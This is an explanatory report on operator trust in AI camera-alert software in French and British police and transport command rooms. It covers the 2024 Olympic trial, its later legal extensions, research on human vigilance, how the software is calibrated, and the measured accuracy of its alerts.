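# Operator trust and AI camera alerts in police command rooms

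## Police camera rooms and the software that sends them alerts

In a command room, police or transport staff watch live pictures from surveillance cameras and direct colleagues on the ground. Many towns run one, and so do large railway and metro companies. Some of these rooms now also receive alerts from software that analyses the camera feeds as they arrive. When the software detects a pattern that fits a defined event, such as a person in a closed part of a station or an unattended bag on a platform, an alert appears on a screen. Staff then have to check the pictures and decide whether the alert is correct and whether it matters.

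How useful such software is to a town or a railway therefore depends a good deal on the operator who receives its alerts. Correct alerts are wasted on operators who no longer believe them, and operators who trust the software too readily may stop looking at cameras where it misses things. Much of the field evidence on this comes from France, which tried the software around the 2024 Paris Olympics and set up a committee to evaluate it.

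### Inside a command room

Some cameras are fixed and others turn and zoom on command. They send their pictures over a network to servers, which keep a recording for a limited time and pass on the live feed. Staff use a program called a video management system to put a chosen camera on a screen, steer it or replay the last few minutes. In a typical room, desks with a few smaller screens face a wall of large ones. In a big network, even a large wall shows only a fraction of the cameras at any moment, and the rest record with nobody watching.

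The operator watches the feeds and handles alerts. A dispatcher takes calls, talks to patrols by radio and decides whom to send, though in a small room the operator may do this too. Patrols go to the spot, and the operator often learns from their radio reports whether the camera showed what it seemed to show. The user organisation is the police force, town or transport company that runs the room.

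Operators choose which camera to watch in one of two ways. On a quiet shift, an operator cycles through the cameras on her own initiative, checking places such as the forecourt, the taxi rank and the back stairs where thefts cluster. She does not know whether there is anything to find, and usually there is not. At other times, someone outside the room prompts her to look. A passenger presses an emergency button, a shopkeeper phones, or a patrol asks for a view of the next street, and the operator goes straight to the nearest camera with a location and a rough description.

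Like the phone call, a software alert names a camera and an event, but no person has seen anything yet. So the operator starts with an alert check, which French rooms call *levée de doute* (the removal of doubt). She looks at the live picture or replays the seconds before the alert, then decides whether the event is real and worth acting on. Technicians have to calibrate the software for each camera before operators can use it. They draw detection zones, the parts of the picture in which the software looks for an event, and set thresholds and delays, such as how long a bag must stand alone before it triggers an alert.

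The main argument for the software is that operators have too many cameras to watch. SNCF, the French national railway, has about 70,000 cameras, 20,000 in stations and 50,000 on trains, for a few dozen video operators, according to the Comité d’évaluation's report on the French trial, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (2025). Even if fifty operators were on duty at once, a generous assumption, and watched only the stations, each would have 400 cameras. Checking each camera for ten seconds would take more than an hour, far longer than a theft or a fall lasts.

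The committee describes the software as an aid to decisions, never a replacement for the human. Laurent Nuñez, the interior minister, likewise said in a Senate debate covered in Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »* that the software only assists operators who face many screens and need an alert when something abnormal happens. The arithmetic shows that nobody can watch everything, but it does not establish whether the alerts send operators to the right camera. In the trial, the alerts' accuracy varied widely by type of event.

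### Trust, and the words that people confuse with it

Take an operator on a night shift at a railway company, with software that flags people who cross the fence of a train depot.

*Trust* is the operator's belief that the software will help her in an uncertain situation. At the start of the shift, she expects an alert if someone climbs the fence. This expectation is an attitude she holds before she does anything.

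*Compliance* means acting on an alert. When one arrives from the depot, the operator stops watching the station concourse, opens the depot camera and, if she sees a figure, tells the dispatcher. *Reliance* means watching less because the software has sent no alerts. An operator is relying on the software if she leaves the depot cameras out of her rounds because an hour has passed without an alert from there. Compliance and reliance can vary independently. If the software sends many false alerts but misses hardly anyone, she has reason to doubt each alert, but also reason not to check the depot cameras when no alert comes.

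Neither compliance nor reliance is a fault in itself. Being able to rely on accurate software is a large part of the reason for buying it, because it frees her to watch other cameras. *Over-reliance* is compliance or reliance beyond what the software's accuracy justifies. She over-relies if she has a patrol sent to the fence without looking at the picture when most alerts there come from foxes, or if she drops the depot from her rounds although the software regularly misses people at the unlit end. Judging whether she over-relies requires knowing how accurate the software is on that particular fence, as well as how she behaves.

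*Complementarity* means that people and software together do better than either would alone. Suppose the software detects a climber at the depot while the operator is following a fight on the concourse, which the software has no setting to detect, and patrols are sent to both. One night like this suggests complementarity but doesn't establish it. That requires comparing what the operator and the software detect together with what each would have detected alone.

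An operator's satisfaction with the software proves none of these. She may like it because it is easy to use or because it seldom interrupts her, which could be because it misses most events. She may comply with every alert because a supervisor reads the log, while believing hardly any of them. She also cannot count, from her desk, the events that she and the software both missed. In France, the Comité d’évaluation found staff expectations and trust high overall, and in the same report judged the software's operational value limited but real.

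### The French trial

Before May 2023, the French towns of Nice, Marseille, Saint-Étienne and Valenciennes had acquired systems under "safe city" projects, and SNCF and the Paris transport company RATP had their own programmes. The legal basis for all of these was uncertain. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 on the Olympic and Paralympic Games then allowed algorithms to analyse images from surveillance cameras and drones in real time, as an experiment, until 31 March 2025. The only permitted purpose was the security of sporting, recreational and cultural events with a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. The software could be used in and around the venues, on public transport and on the roads that served them.

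It could look for eight kinds of event:

- a person or vehicle in a forbidden area
- a person or vehicle moving against the permitted direction
- too dense a crowd
- a sudden crowd movement
- an abandoned object
- a firearm
- the start of a fire
- a person on the ground after a fall

The rules excluded facial recognition, so an operator could learn from an alert that someone was lying on a platform, but not who it was. Separate rules cover software that searches recorded footage for a criminal investigation, and people often confuse the two in public debate. In December 2024 the CNIL, the French data protection authority, gave formal notice to the interior ministry and six towns over one such program, Briefcam, and noted a single case in which investigators had used its facial recognition. The Comité d’évaluation points out that this was unrelated to the trial.

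Whether a use was allowed depended on the place as well as the kind of event. A case before the Conseil d’État, France's highest administrative court, concerned software meant to flag intrusions at school entrances. Intrusion was on the list of eight events, but the CNIL had concluded that existing law did not allow this use.

The Paris police prefecture, SNCF, RATP and the town of Cannes used the software in the trial. In 2024 the trial covered about 800 cameras at about 70 places, over some thirty events. SNCF alone owns roughly ninety times as many cameras. Because time was short, the administration signed one national contract, divided into regional and transport lots. The first-ranked supplier in each lot kept the work unless it turned a job down. Wintics ranked first for the Paris region and for Paris transport and never turned a job down, so the prefecture, SNCF and RATP all used its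 software. Only Cannes used the rival product, from Videtics, so most of the French evidence is about Wintics's software.

The user organisations also had little time to get used to that product, with about four months for first tests before the Games. Members of the evaluation committee made their earliest visit to a set-up test on 3 March 2024, during a Depeche Mode concert in Paris. The law let the organisations run the software only to secure a qualifying event, so they could not adjust it beforehand on ordinary days. The prefecture used it sparingly during the Olympics, partly because it lacked staff and experience. There were so many police, soldiers, private guards and volunteers by then that automatic detection became less of a priority. The teams at the Stade de France and in Cannes had more chance to adapt both the software and their own routines because they returned for one event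 after another.

The evaluation committee was largely independent, but one of its two groups consisted of the software's users, including the police, SNCF and RATP. The other consisted of members of parliament, specialists in data protection, digital technology and civil liberties, and a mayor whose town had stayed out of the trial. Members visited command rooms before, during and after the Games and talked to operators directly, which makes the report useful for understanding operators' trust. But its figures came from the user organisations' own records of their tests, and the prefecture failed to tell the committee in time about a few Olympic sites, including Versailles and the park at La Courneuve. The evaluation took about nine months and had to leave out the last tests before March 2025.

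### The law after March 2025

Parliament first tried to prolong the trial through an amendment to a bill on transport security. On 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council, which can review French laws before they take effect, held that the amendment had no link, even indirect, to the original bill. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group that campaigns against the software, cites the ruling in a later submission to the Council. The Council objected to the procedure and did not address the merits of the software. But the trial's original end date had already passed, and the Comité d’évaluation had described the trial as the only framework in which police could use this kind of real-time analysis for prevention. On that reading, the organisations using the software had lost their legal basis for doing so.

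The next attempt came in the bill on the 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps, where article 35 set a new end date of 31 December 2027. The bill was still before the National Assembly in December 2025, so the gap lasted at least eight months. *Amendement N° CL45* (Guitton, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) proposed ending the trial a year earlier, but it failed. According to a committee record of the Assemblée nationale, the rapporteur, the deputy in charge of examining the bill's security provisions, worried instead that the evaluations so far had allowed no final conclusions and that the new date still fell short of the Games. When deputies and senators met to agree on a common text, they kept the extension and strengthened the ethical support for staff who take part in the trial, according to the record of the Sénat.

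In 2026 the government sought to push that date back by putting a second extension into the RIPOST bill, a broad public-order measure that also dealt with illegal raves, laughing gas and street racing. Marie-Pierre de La Gontrie, one of two senators who had reported on the 2023 law, told the minister that he had always found the software wonderful even though the results were not that good, Public Sénat reported. The extension dropped out of the bill at one stage, and the government had to table an amendment in the Assemblée nationale to restore it. Parliament passed the bill on 21 July 2026. The Constitutional Council upheld nearly all of it on 14 August, according to the interior minister's account in *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l’essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST* (Başhoruz, 2026). The extension is now article 50 of the law, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST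 adoptée* (2026).

The trial now runs to 31 December 2030. The new list of places probably matters more to people in command rooms than the date. The final text published by the Sénat adds buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, whether permanently or in exceptional circumstances. Authorisations last one month for events and up to three months for exceptional circumstances, and both are renewable. At a site with a permanent risk, the authorisation lasts as long as the camera system's own, so an operator there could work with alerts every day, whereas in 2024 most operators had them for the length of a concert, a match or a festival. An authorisation must still end as soon as the conditions for it no longer hold.

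The transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, has named the Gare du Nord in Paris, airports and Marseille's Saint-Charles station as possible sites, Başhoruz reports. On 9 September 2026 the official list was still unknown, and La Quadrature du Net was asking which companies would supply the software and whether the evaluation committee would continue. The law moves the government's next evaluation report from 2027 to 2030. It is unclear how many cameras, if any, the software has analysed since March 2025. In August 2026 *Le volet transport de la loi Ripost validé par le Conseil constitutionnel*, in Ville, Rail & Transports, described the trial as already under way, but this may mean only that the law allowed it.

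## What operators see and miss without software

Operators miss a lot without software, though how much depends on what they are looking for and how many pictures they are watching. The software's usefulness depends partly on how much they miss. A program that detects only half of the falls on a platform is worth having if operators would see one in ten without it, but adds much less if they already see nearly all of them. Measurements from working command rooms are scarce, so most detection rates come from laboratories, where the task is simpler and the experimenter knows the right answer.

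### The twenty-minute claim

A common argument for buying camera software is that an operator's attention falls sharply after about twenty minutes. In Security Magazine's *Boosting Detection with Video Analytics*, James White, the head of a contracting company that works for the military, says that detection rates drop after twenty minutes of staring at monitors. He also says that the human detection rate for activity on video is only 7% to 15%, a figure that is hard to interpret without knowing the task. Avigilon's *Self-Learning Video Analytics* (2023), a white paper from a company that sells cameras and software, plots "attention capacity" in per cent over thirty minutes and compares it with several kinds of detection software.

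The claim seems to go back to one of Avigilon's sources, a 1999 guide by Mary Green of Sandia National Laboratories called *The Appropriate and Effective Use of Security Technologies in U.S. Schools*. Green describes experiments that Sandia had run for the Department of Energy about twenty years earlier, in which a person watched one or more monitors for particular events for several hours a day. She writes that most people's attention had fallen well below acceptable levels after twenty minutes. She gives no detection rates, number of participants or reference for the tests, and she does not explain how Sandia measured attention or what level it considered acceptable.

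The claim rests on a short summary of tests from around 1980. Green used it to discourage schools from paying staff to watch corridors all day. She still thought live watching could make sense for a limited period when staff expected trouble, such as a lunch hour when thieves often broke into parked cars.

Attention declines as people monitor a screen. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and have studied it since the radar watches of the Second World War. When a picture changes little for a long time, a person may keep looking at it while thinking about something else. *Human Factors of CCTV* (Schreibers, Landman and Pikaar, 2012) describes an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues that is fairly similar to camera work. Participants watched videos of people grasping objects, such as a knife or a hairdryer, and had to pick out the rare threatening actions. As time went on, they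 detected fewer of these actions and found the work harder.

How fast attention declines seems to depend on the task. The ergonomists Wood and Clarke, whose advice Schreibers and colleagues also report, say that operators stay more attentive if they work in twenty-minute blocks with five-minute rests. For inspecting level crossings, they advise less than five minutes in total. But they also mention sources that accept up to three hours of general surveillance at a stretch. Twenty minutes may be a sensible length for some kinds of watching, but the evidence doesn't support the idea that attention collapses at a fixed point.

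### Too many pictures at once

In 1973 Tickner and Poulton tested how well people could detect suspicious events while watching several television pictures at once. The pictures simulated prison camera footage with a great deal of movement. Accuracy was 83% with four monitors, 84% with nine and 64% with sixteen, according to *Looking for trouble* (Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler, 2013).

Sulman, Sanocki and colleagues (2008), in *How Effective is Human Visual Surveillance Performance?*, found a much lower limit. They divided one computer monitor into either four or nine cells, each with two to four objects moving around in it. Observers had to signal whenever an object entered a small forbidden square in the middle of a cell, which is a bare version of the intrusion alert that the French law allows. They missed 20% of these events with four cells and 60% with nine. They also did worse when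 two or three events came close together. (Avigilon lists this experiment among its sources as well, although it compared numbers of displays and not the early and late minutes of a watch.)

Nine pictures were manageable in one experiment and far too many in the other because the tasks differed in what people had to follow. In the harder task, nine cells held between 18 and 36 moving objects, any of which could enter a forbidden square at any time. Schreibers and colleagues cite a limit of around four objects in experiments where people track several at once. A suspicious act in a prison yard may last longer or stand out more than a dot crossing a line, so a quick look at each picture may be enough. Either way, the number of screens is a poor measure of how much an operator can watch.

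Guidelines still tend to be based on the number of screens, and the highest number Schreibers and colleagues found in any of them was sixteen. Wood and Clarke recommend no more than nine pictures if there is considerable movement, and up to sixteen if there is little. In another trial by Wood, ten traffic operators detected objects on the hard shoulder more reliably but somewhat more slowly with one picture at a time than with four on a screen. These numbers are less exact than they look, because many of the experiments used analogue equipment and reports often leave out the screen size or viewing distance.

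Real control rooms far exceed the guidelines. In research for the Home Office, Martin Gill and colleagues surveyed eleven control rooms run by British councils and private security firms. Stainer and colleagues report that each operator in these rooms was responsible for 27 to 520 cameras, and that the monitors showed up to 175 feeds at once. Gill's team found that operators with more than about 100 cameras each were substantially less likely to detect an incident and switched to reacting to calls. SNCF's operators have hundreds of station cameras each, far more than that number.

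### Rare events

Most camera footage is of no interest to the police, and this makes the exceptions harder to see. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent photographs, to simulate checking luggage with a scanner. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred did, they missed 30%. They also decided much faster that a picture contained no tool.

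People may miss rare targets because they learn to expect nothing and stop looking too soon. Some of these errors may also come from haste, since letting people correct their last answer can eliminate the extra misses in certain displays, though not in realistic X-ray images of luggage.

The effect gets stronger as targets get rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes research by the psychologist Stephen Mitroff on a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. Players detected 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

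This problem has been hard to fix through training or changes to how the work is organised. Wolfe and other researchers later tried seven remedies, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017). Having two people search together did not help, and neither did forcing people to answer more slowly. The only remedy that worked was mixing in short periods with many targets and telling people whether they had been right, but this also made them report more targets that were not there.

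People miss rare targets more often in continuous displays as well as in luggage images. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* (2022), people looked for two targets at once, missed the rarer one more often and took longer to respond when they did detect it. Giving up early can't be the whole explanation for a live camera, because the feed continues, whereas a scanner operator has to declare each bag safe before the next one comes. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) attributes misses in moving displays to a different cause. Roughly, people who hardly ever see a target seem to need stronger evidence before they treat something as a possible one.

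If this carries over to command rooms, operators should be worst at spotting the events that justify the cameras. Firearms appear on station cameras far less often than in one picture in a hundred. An operator may work for years without seeing one, and no laboratory experiment can reproduce a gap that long.

### Choosing which camera to watch

In the screen experiments, the event always appeared on a screen in front of the participant, but operators in a real room first have to call up the right camera. Stainer and colleagues studied how they do this by putting a lightweight eye-tracker on two operators of Tayside Police in Dundee, one with about ten years' experience and the other with about two. Their room received pictures from around 100 cameras and showed them on a wall of 47 monitors. Each operator also had a spot monitor, a separate screen for one chosen camera.

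The researchers recorded each operator for fifteen minutes during a morning, an afternoon and a night shift. Both operators spent more than 90% of each session looking at the spot monitor. The more experienced operator never looked at the wall during the morning or night session. The other glanced at it for a few seconds now and then, possibly to see whether anything deserved a closer look.

On average, the experienced operator changed cameras every 62 seconds and the newer one every 27. At those speeds, a full round of 100 cameras would take the experienced operator about an hour and three quarters and the newer one 45 minutes. Both instead chose cameras where they expected trouble at that time of day. They ignored some cameras facing nightclubs in the morning and afternoon, then watched them for a large part of the night.

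Ninety minutes with two people in one city is weak evidence, and the researchers didn't count what the operators missed. But if other rooms are at all similar, the experiments with nine or sixteen pictures test a task that operators mostly avoid. Operators get around the limits of attention by watching one picture, so they don't see the others. A fully alert operator can still miss a robbery because it is happening on a camera she hasn't called up. More breaks or better concentration wouldn't help her see it, but an alert might, if the software is analysing that camera.

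Working through a list of places like this also leaves less time to follow up on incidents. Schreibers and colleagues describe a study by Dubbeld of a room with 1,100 camera views and three operators, or two at night. The operators looked at each view only briefly. After reporting an incident to the police, they switched to other cameras at once instead of waiting for the patrol to arrive, because the other views would otherwise have gone unwatched for too long.

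Even when a call from outside gives the location, the operator still has to work out which camera shows it. *Searching in CCTV* (2021), an experiment with 27 camera scenes, notes that operators usually get a spoken request for a certain pub or shop, and that people search less efficiently from words than from an image of what they want. According to Schreibers and colleagues, Keval and Sasse, whose *Not the Usual Suspects* (2010) examined how the design of camera systems affects operators' work, are among those who found that operators need local knowledge to locate cameras. They also found that security control rooms commonly had too many screens for each operator.

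### What experience improves

Experience apparently does little to help people read a single scene. Stainer and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Troscianko and colleagues and by Grant and Williams, in which untrained people did as well as trained operators at watching a video and predicting whether it would turn violent.

*Suspiciousness perception in dynamic scenes* (Howard, Troscianko and colleagues, 2013) compared 33 students with eleven operators who worked in Manchester city council's control room. Both groups watched one-minute clips from ten Manchester cameras and pushed a joystick forward according to how suspicious the scene looked at that moment, while an eye-tracker recorded where they were looking. The operators agreed with one another more than the students did, both on what was suspicious and on where to look. The spread of the operators' gaze was 19% of the size of the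 picture, compared with 22% for the students. On average, the operators found the clips no more suspicious than the students did.

The operators were also slower. Their ratings followed their eye movements by about 2.2 seconds, compared with 0.6 for the students. They may have been waiting to see how a scene developed, but that is only a guess. Besides their training, the groups differed in age and sex: the operators were mostly men with an average age of 37, and the students were mostly women with an average age of 20. More importantly, the operators' agreement with one another doesn't show that they were right, because the joystick recorded suspicion, and eleven colleagues from the same room can share a mistaken idea of what a thief looks like.

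The stronger case for experience is that operators know the place. Gill and colleagues say an effective operator needs to know the area, the camera positions and local crime, and needs the technical skill to follow a person from one camera to the next. Neyland describes how operators decide whether a scene is normal using the time, the location, earlier reports and conversations with police officers, context that a student in a laboratory doesn't have. Operators may ignore a group of people standing around at midday but pay attention to the same group in the middle of the night.

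People are poor at noticing changes in static objects, which is why Gill and colleagues expect operators to have trouble spotting unattended bags and vehicles. People also overlook changes that happen during a blink or a flicker in the picture. They underestimate how prone they are to this even when they know about it, according to a review by Hillstrom, Hope and Nee that Schreibers and colleagues cite. The French list of permitted alerts includes abandoned objects, which operators probably detect poorly without software.

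An individual command room could measure how low its own operators' detection rate is. In *Optimising CCTV footage review*, Hillstrom, Hope and Nee (2008) recommended periodically testing people who search recordings, using footage made for the purpose. A room could do something similar with its live feeds by having colleagues leave a bag or lie down on a platform, and counting how often the operators notice.

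### Whom operators choose to watch

The expectations that help operators find the right street also influence whom they watch. In the best-known study of this, Clive Norris and Gary Armstrong observed operators in three British control rooms in the 1990s. In *The Maximum Surveillance Society* (1999), they reported that operators singled out young men, and black people in particular, more often than their share of the population would suggest. Operators frequently followed people for no obvious reason, and did so more often when the person was black.

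The people on a shopping street on a Saturday night are not a cross-section of the town, so some imbalance relative to the town's population would appear even if operators chose people at random. This doesn't explain the difference in how often operators had a visible reason to follow someone.

People in the room may also find such habits hard to notice. Stainer and colleagues suggest that operators could base their expectations partly on general associations, such as between drug use and violence in an area, and partly on past successes with certain cameras. Operators could learn to expect offences from certain kinds of people in the same way. An operator who mostly follows young men will mostly catch young men, and she will seem to have been right to follow them because nobody logs the offences of the people she never followed.

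## How a camera feed becomes an alert

Detection software simultaneously analyses all the cameras that the user organisation has connected to it, including those an operator would leave out of her rounds. It can't analyse unconnected cameras, and it detects only the types of event that technicians have selected for each camera. SNCF has 11,000 fixed cameras in Paris-region stations, according to the Comité d’évaluation, and analysed about 300 of them at a time during the trial. Each camera needed a paid licence and its own calibration, and analysing more cameras would also have required more servers.

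This section explains the steps using the example of someone climbing down from a metro platform onto the track. The example is useful because the French software detected intrusions fairly well but still made some instructive mistakes.

### From picture to message

First, a fixed camera films the platform and the track. RATP's cameras usually hang no more than 2.7 metres above the floor and about three metres from the platform edge. Some products run the detection program inside the camera, but in the French trial it ran on servers that received streams from ordinary cameras.

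The stream has to carry enough pictures per second for the detector to work. It may carry too few when a camera depends on the mobile network, as many of the Paris police prefecture's temporary cameras did. At the Stade de France, where the 4G network had no spare capacity, the prefecture sent the pictures over unused optical fibre instead.

The detector is a program that the supplier has trained on examples. For falls, the examples are many short clips, each labelled to show whether it contains a fall. The French products did not keep learning from live pictures after delivery, and the law barred anyone from collecting footage from the trial to train them further. The suppliers still improved their training after users reported problems, but only some of the resulting updates reached the system in time for the Olympics.

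When someone climbs down onto the track, the software outlines the person in the picture and checks whether the outline is inside the detection zone. It deletes the outline straight after this check. If the outline meets the conditions for an alert, the software sends the video management system a short message with the camera, date, time and type of event. The committee gives the example of camera C100, 31 July 2024, 12:15, crowd movement. The message doesn't mark the person in the picture, so the operator has to look for what triggered it.

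### Drawing the detection zone

A technician begins calibration by choosing which of the eight permitted events to look for on each camera, and can choose several for the same camera. During the Olympics, SNCF ran 420 analyses on 316 cameras: 161 for abandoned objects, 109 for intrusion, 100 for crowd movement and 50 for crowd density. The technician then draws the detection zone as a polygon on the camera's picture. Next, the team runs the software on live pictures without passing alerts to operators, counts the false alerts and adjusts the settings.

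The obvious zone for the metro track, a polygon along the rails, can cause false alerts because a picture has only two dimensions. When a passenger stands near the platform edge, her head and upper body cover part of the track behind her in the picture, even though both feet are on the platform. The software detects part of a person inside the zone and reports an intrusion. The Comité d’évaluation considers this perspective error the main difficulty with intrusion alerts, and a large share of the false alerts in the early tests came from badly placed zones.

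A technician can shrink the zone so that fewer passengers overlap with it, but then it covers less of the track. Some cases are ambiguous wherever the zone's boundary is drawn. For example, a person sitting on the platform edge is in real danger, but she appears on camera partly on the platform and partly on the track. Passengers also step through the zone to get on and off trains, and SNCF's software at first reported them as intruders because it could not separate the outline of the train clearly enough.

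Finding such errors takes time, since many appear only in certain conditions. According to *Bilan de la mise en œuvre de la loi* (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025), SNCF told the senators that calibration should last several days or even weeks, to cover different crowds, light and weather, as well as animals and staff at work. SNCF took almost two weeks for its first events and RATP took ten days before the Olympics, while Cannes had four days before its film festival.

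An interior ministry official had to be present whenever the software was calibrated, because the rules treated calibration as part of its design. Cannes complained to Dumont and de La Gontrie that the official's presence added nothing and severely limited the time available. SNCF wanted to take over the responsibility itself. A short event may end before an error can be fixed. During the Nice–Cannes marathon, the software had the permitted direction of movement reversed, and the supplier did not manage to correct it before the race ended.

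### Thresholds and delays

For some events, technicians set a numerical limit as well as a zone. For crowd density, the limit is the number of people in the zone or per square metre. For crowd movement, it is a speed. For abandoned bags, it is a length of time. Software that is working as configured will trigger an alert for a suitcase left longer than that, even if its owner is standing just outside the picture.

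Technicians also set a minimum delay between alerts for the same event in the same zone. Without it, a maintenance worker who spends ten minutes on the track would set off one alert after another. But during the delay, a second person could climb down without triggering an alert. RATP shortened the delay to 30 seconds because its stations were so busy, so the same worker could still set off about twenty alerts. User organisations can also restrict the analysis to certain hours, for instance to exclude the night if nobody is on duty to handle alerts.

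### Why the camera has to stay still

A detection zone is drawn for one camera view and no longer fits if an operator turns the camera or zooms in. The Comité d’évaluation describes two possible results, depending on how the software handles zones. If the zone stays tied to the original place, it may fall outside the picture, and the software then analyses nothing. If the zone moves with the camera, it covers the wrong area. A polygon drawn for the track might now lie across the platform, and the software would treat every passenger there as an intruder.

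SNCF used no cameras with optical zoom in the trial. The prefecture installed separate cameras without zoom for the software and concluded that fixed cameras should be reserved for it, because staff disrupt the settings whenever they turn or zoom a camera.

Operators can't follow a person down a street or zoom in on a pair of hands with a camera that has to stay still for the software to work, and those tasks are a large part of what they use cameras for. Railways and metros lose little, since most of their cameras are fixed anyway, but towns lose more. Cannes has 997 cameras, most of them steerable, and used the software on 17 that were either fixed or could be locked in position.

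A steerable camera could return to its original view after the operator finishes with it. But the software would miss anything that happened in that view in the meantime, and operators tend to steer a camera when something is happening nearby. When the committee reported in January 2025, the prefecture was still considering whether the software should have its own cameras or share the ordinary ones.

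A knock, a vandal or a maintenance crew can shift a fixed camera's view, which causes many false alerts and missed events until someone redraws the zones. Dumont and de La Gontrie note that SNCF had to correct its alert counts from April 2024 because of one vandalised camera. Mounting cameras higher protects them, but the software then detects people less well because they appear smaller and at a steeper angle.

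### How often the alerts were correct

The usual measure is precision, the share of alerts that are correct. Here an alert counts as correct if the event took place as the settings define it. An alert about a maintenance worker on the track is therefore correct, but it is an operational false positive because the operator has no use for it. A technical false positive is an alert for something that did not happen, such as the one about the passenger whose head seemed to be over the rails.

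The table gives the counts that the Comité d’évaluation published, except for SNCF's crowd density figure, which comes from Dumont and de La Gontrie.

| User organisation and period | Event | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Intrusion | 1,222 | 324 | 79% |
| RATP, Olympics | Crowd density | 305 | 41 | 88% |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 22% |
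| SNCF, six events | Intrusion | 660 | 233 | 74% |
| SNCF, six events | Crowd density | 28 | 0 | 100% |
| SNCF, six events | Abandoned object | 206 | 423 | 33% |
| Police prefecture, Paralympics | Crowd density | 359 | 42 | 90% |
| Police prefecture, Paralympics | Wrong direction | 21 | 0 | 100% |
| Police prefecture, Paralympics | Start of a fire | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| Police prefecture, Paralympics | Crowd movement | 2 | 0 | 100% |

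All of these figures concern Wintics's software. RATP and SNCF obtained similar results for intrusion and poor results for abandoned objects, so one transport company's cameras or counting habits are less likely to explain the pattern. The percentages for fire and crowd movement are based on too few alerts to be reliable. The prefecture kept no statistics during the Olympics themselves.

Calibration seems to have made the alerts considerably more accurate. During SNCF's 23 days of set-up before the Games, 225 of 662 alerts (34%) were correct. Over the six events that followed, about 58% were correct, though part of this rise may have come from a different mix of events.

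The committee's claim that more than 80% of SNCF's 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct contradicts its other counts. Since 168 of the 270 alerts about objects were false, at least 684 of the 714 intrusion alerts would have had to be correct for the claim to hold, but SNCF counted only 660 correct intrusion alerts across all six events. SNCF's total of 1,552 alerts covers every type of alert, though Dumont and de La Gontrie give it as the number for abandoned objects alone.

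In Cannes, which used Videtics's software, only the detection of intrusions and wrong-way movement worked at all during the film festival. Fewer than 40% of these alerts revealed what the town called a conclusive fact. The town's standard may be stricter than technical correctness, so the figure does not show that Videtics's software was worse than Wintics's.

### What the software gets wrong

Only the prefecture and Cannes tried to detect fallen people, and neither obtained a single correct alert. While setting up the software, the prefecture found that it reported any object of about the right size on the street as a fallen person. The prefecture dropped this type of alert before the operational phase. In Cannes, the software reported the pavement as a fallen person.

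Better outlines would solve only part of this problem. The permitted event is a person on the ground *after a fall*, and someone who has collapsed can look just like someone who has lain down to rest. To tell them apart, the software must detect the fall itself, which may last a second or happen behind other people. Wintics said everyone had known about these limits when the contract was signed. The interior ministry still thought the test was worthwhile.

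Both products raised false fire alerts for car lights, the flashing lights of emergency vehicles, illuminated signs, reflections in the street, and fountains at sunrise or sunset. From a distance, a small flame looks like a bright patch that changes shape, and so do many other things in a city at night.

Abandoned objects are difficult to detect because whether an object is abandoned depends on where its owner is. The software may not identify people, so it can't distinguish a bag's owner from a stranger who stops beside it, and may treat the bag as attended and send no alert. It can also wrongly report a bag as abandoned when the owner is sitting down, is half hidden behind the luggage or wears clothes of the same colour as the floor. The software detected bags well when the space around them was empty, which is rare in stations.

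The software also had trouble telling bags from other things on station floors. Of SNCF's 168 false alerts about objects during the Olympics, station furniture caused 94, and reflections, puddles and patches of light caused 35. At the Gare du Nord, staff had brought in extra furniture after the calibration. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 concerned cleaning equipment such as buckets. The Comité d'évaluation considered it more serious that the software sometimes reported people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people, as objects.

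Cannes was the only place to test firearm detection, because Wintics had judged its own software too weak at detecting guns and left the feature out. At the film festival, the software could raise an alert for an outstretched arm or a person scratching his nose, and it missed some of the pistols that police officers carried close to the body. By the Christmas market, the town had chosen lower cameras and improved the settings. The software then detected the weapons of soldiers on patrol, but it still confused guns with bag straps and pushchairs.

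Outdoor conditions affected every type of event. At the Olympic rowing site in Vaires-sur-Marne, branches in the wind, animals and insects triggered intrusion alerts. The user organisations had calibrated their cameras in fine weather and had to switch some off temporarily when heavy rain fell at the start of the Olympics. The software worked much less well at night, even with infrared. It worked better in station and metro corridors than in open spaces, possibly because of where the corridor cameras are mounted.

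No single camera position suits all events. Intrusion detection works better with a low, close camera. A camera used for crowd counting must be far enough away to show whole bodies, but when it was too high, the software had difficulty separating people who stood close together. In a dense crowd, some people also block others from view completely.

Before the ministry signed the contract, a national testing laboratory ran five competing products on footage that the ministry had made for the tests. Results in the field differed from those in the laboratory. The committee attributes the difference to weather, light, crowds, furniture and camera positions that the suppliers' training clips had not covered.

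### Why rare events produce mostly false alerts

Precision depends on how common the event is as well as how good the software is. Two other measures describe the software more directly. The *hit rate* is the share of real events that trigger an alert, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of uneventful moments that trigger one.

Suppose a metro company analyses a week of footage from 100 track cameras in one-minute clips, about a million in total. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Someone is on the track in 100 of the clips, so the base rate, the share of clips that contain the event, is one in 10,000. The software has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so it reports 90 of the 100 intrusions and raises about 1,000 false alerts on the other 999,900 clips. Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 alerts are correct, a precision of about 8%, even though the software raises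 no alert on 99.9% of the empty clips.

The same calculation works for any event. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, correct alerts make up a share *b* × *h* of all clips and false alerts a share (1 − *b*) × *f*. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

precision = (*b* × *h*) / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

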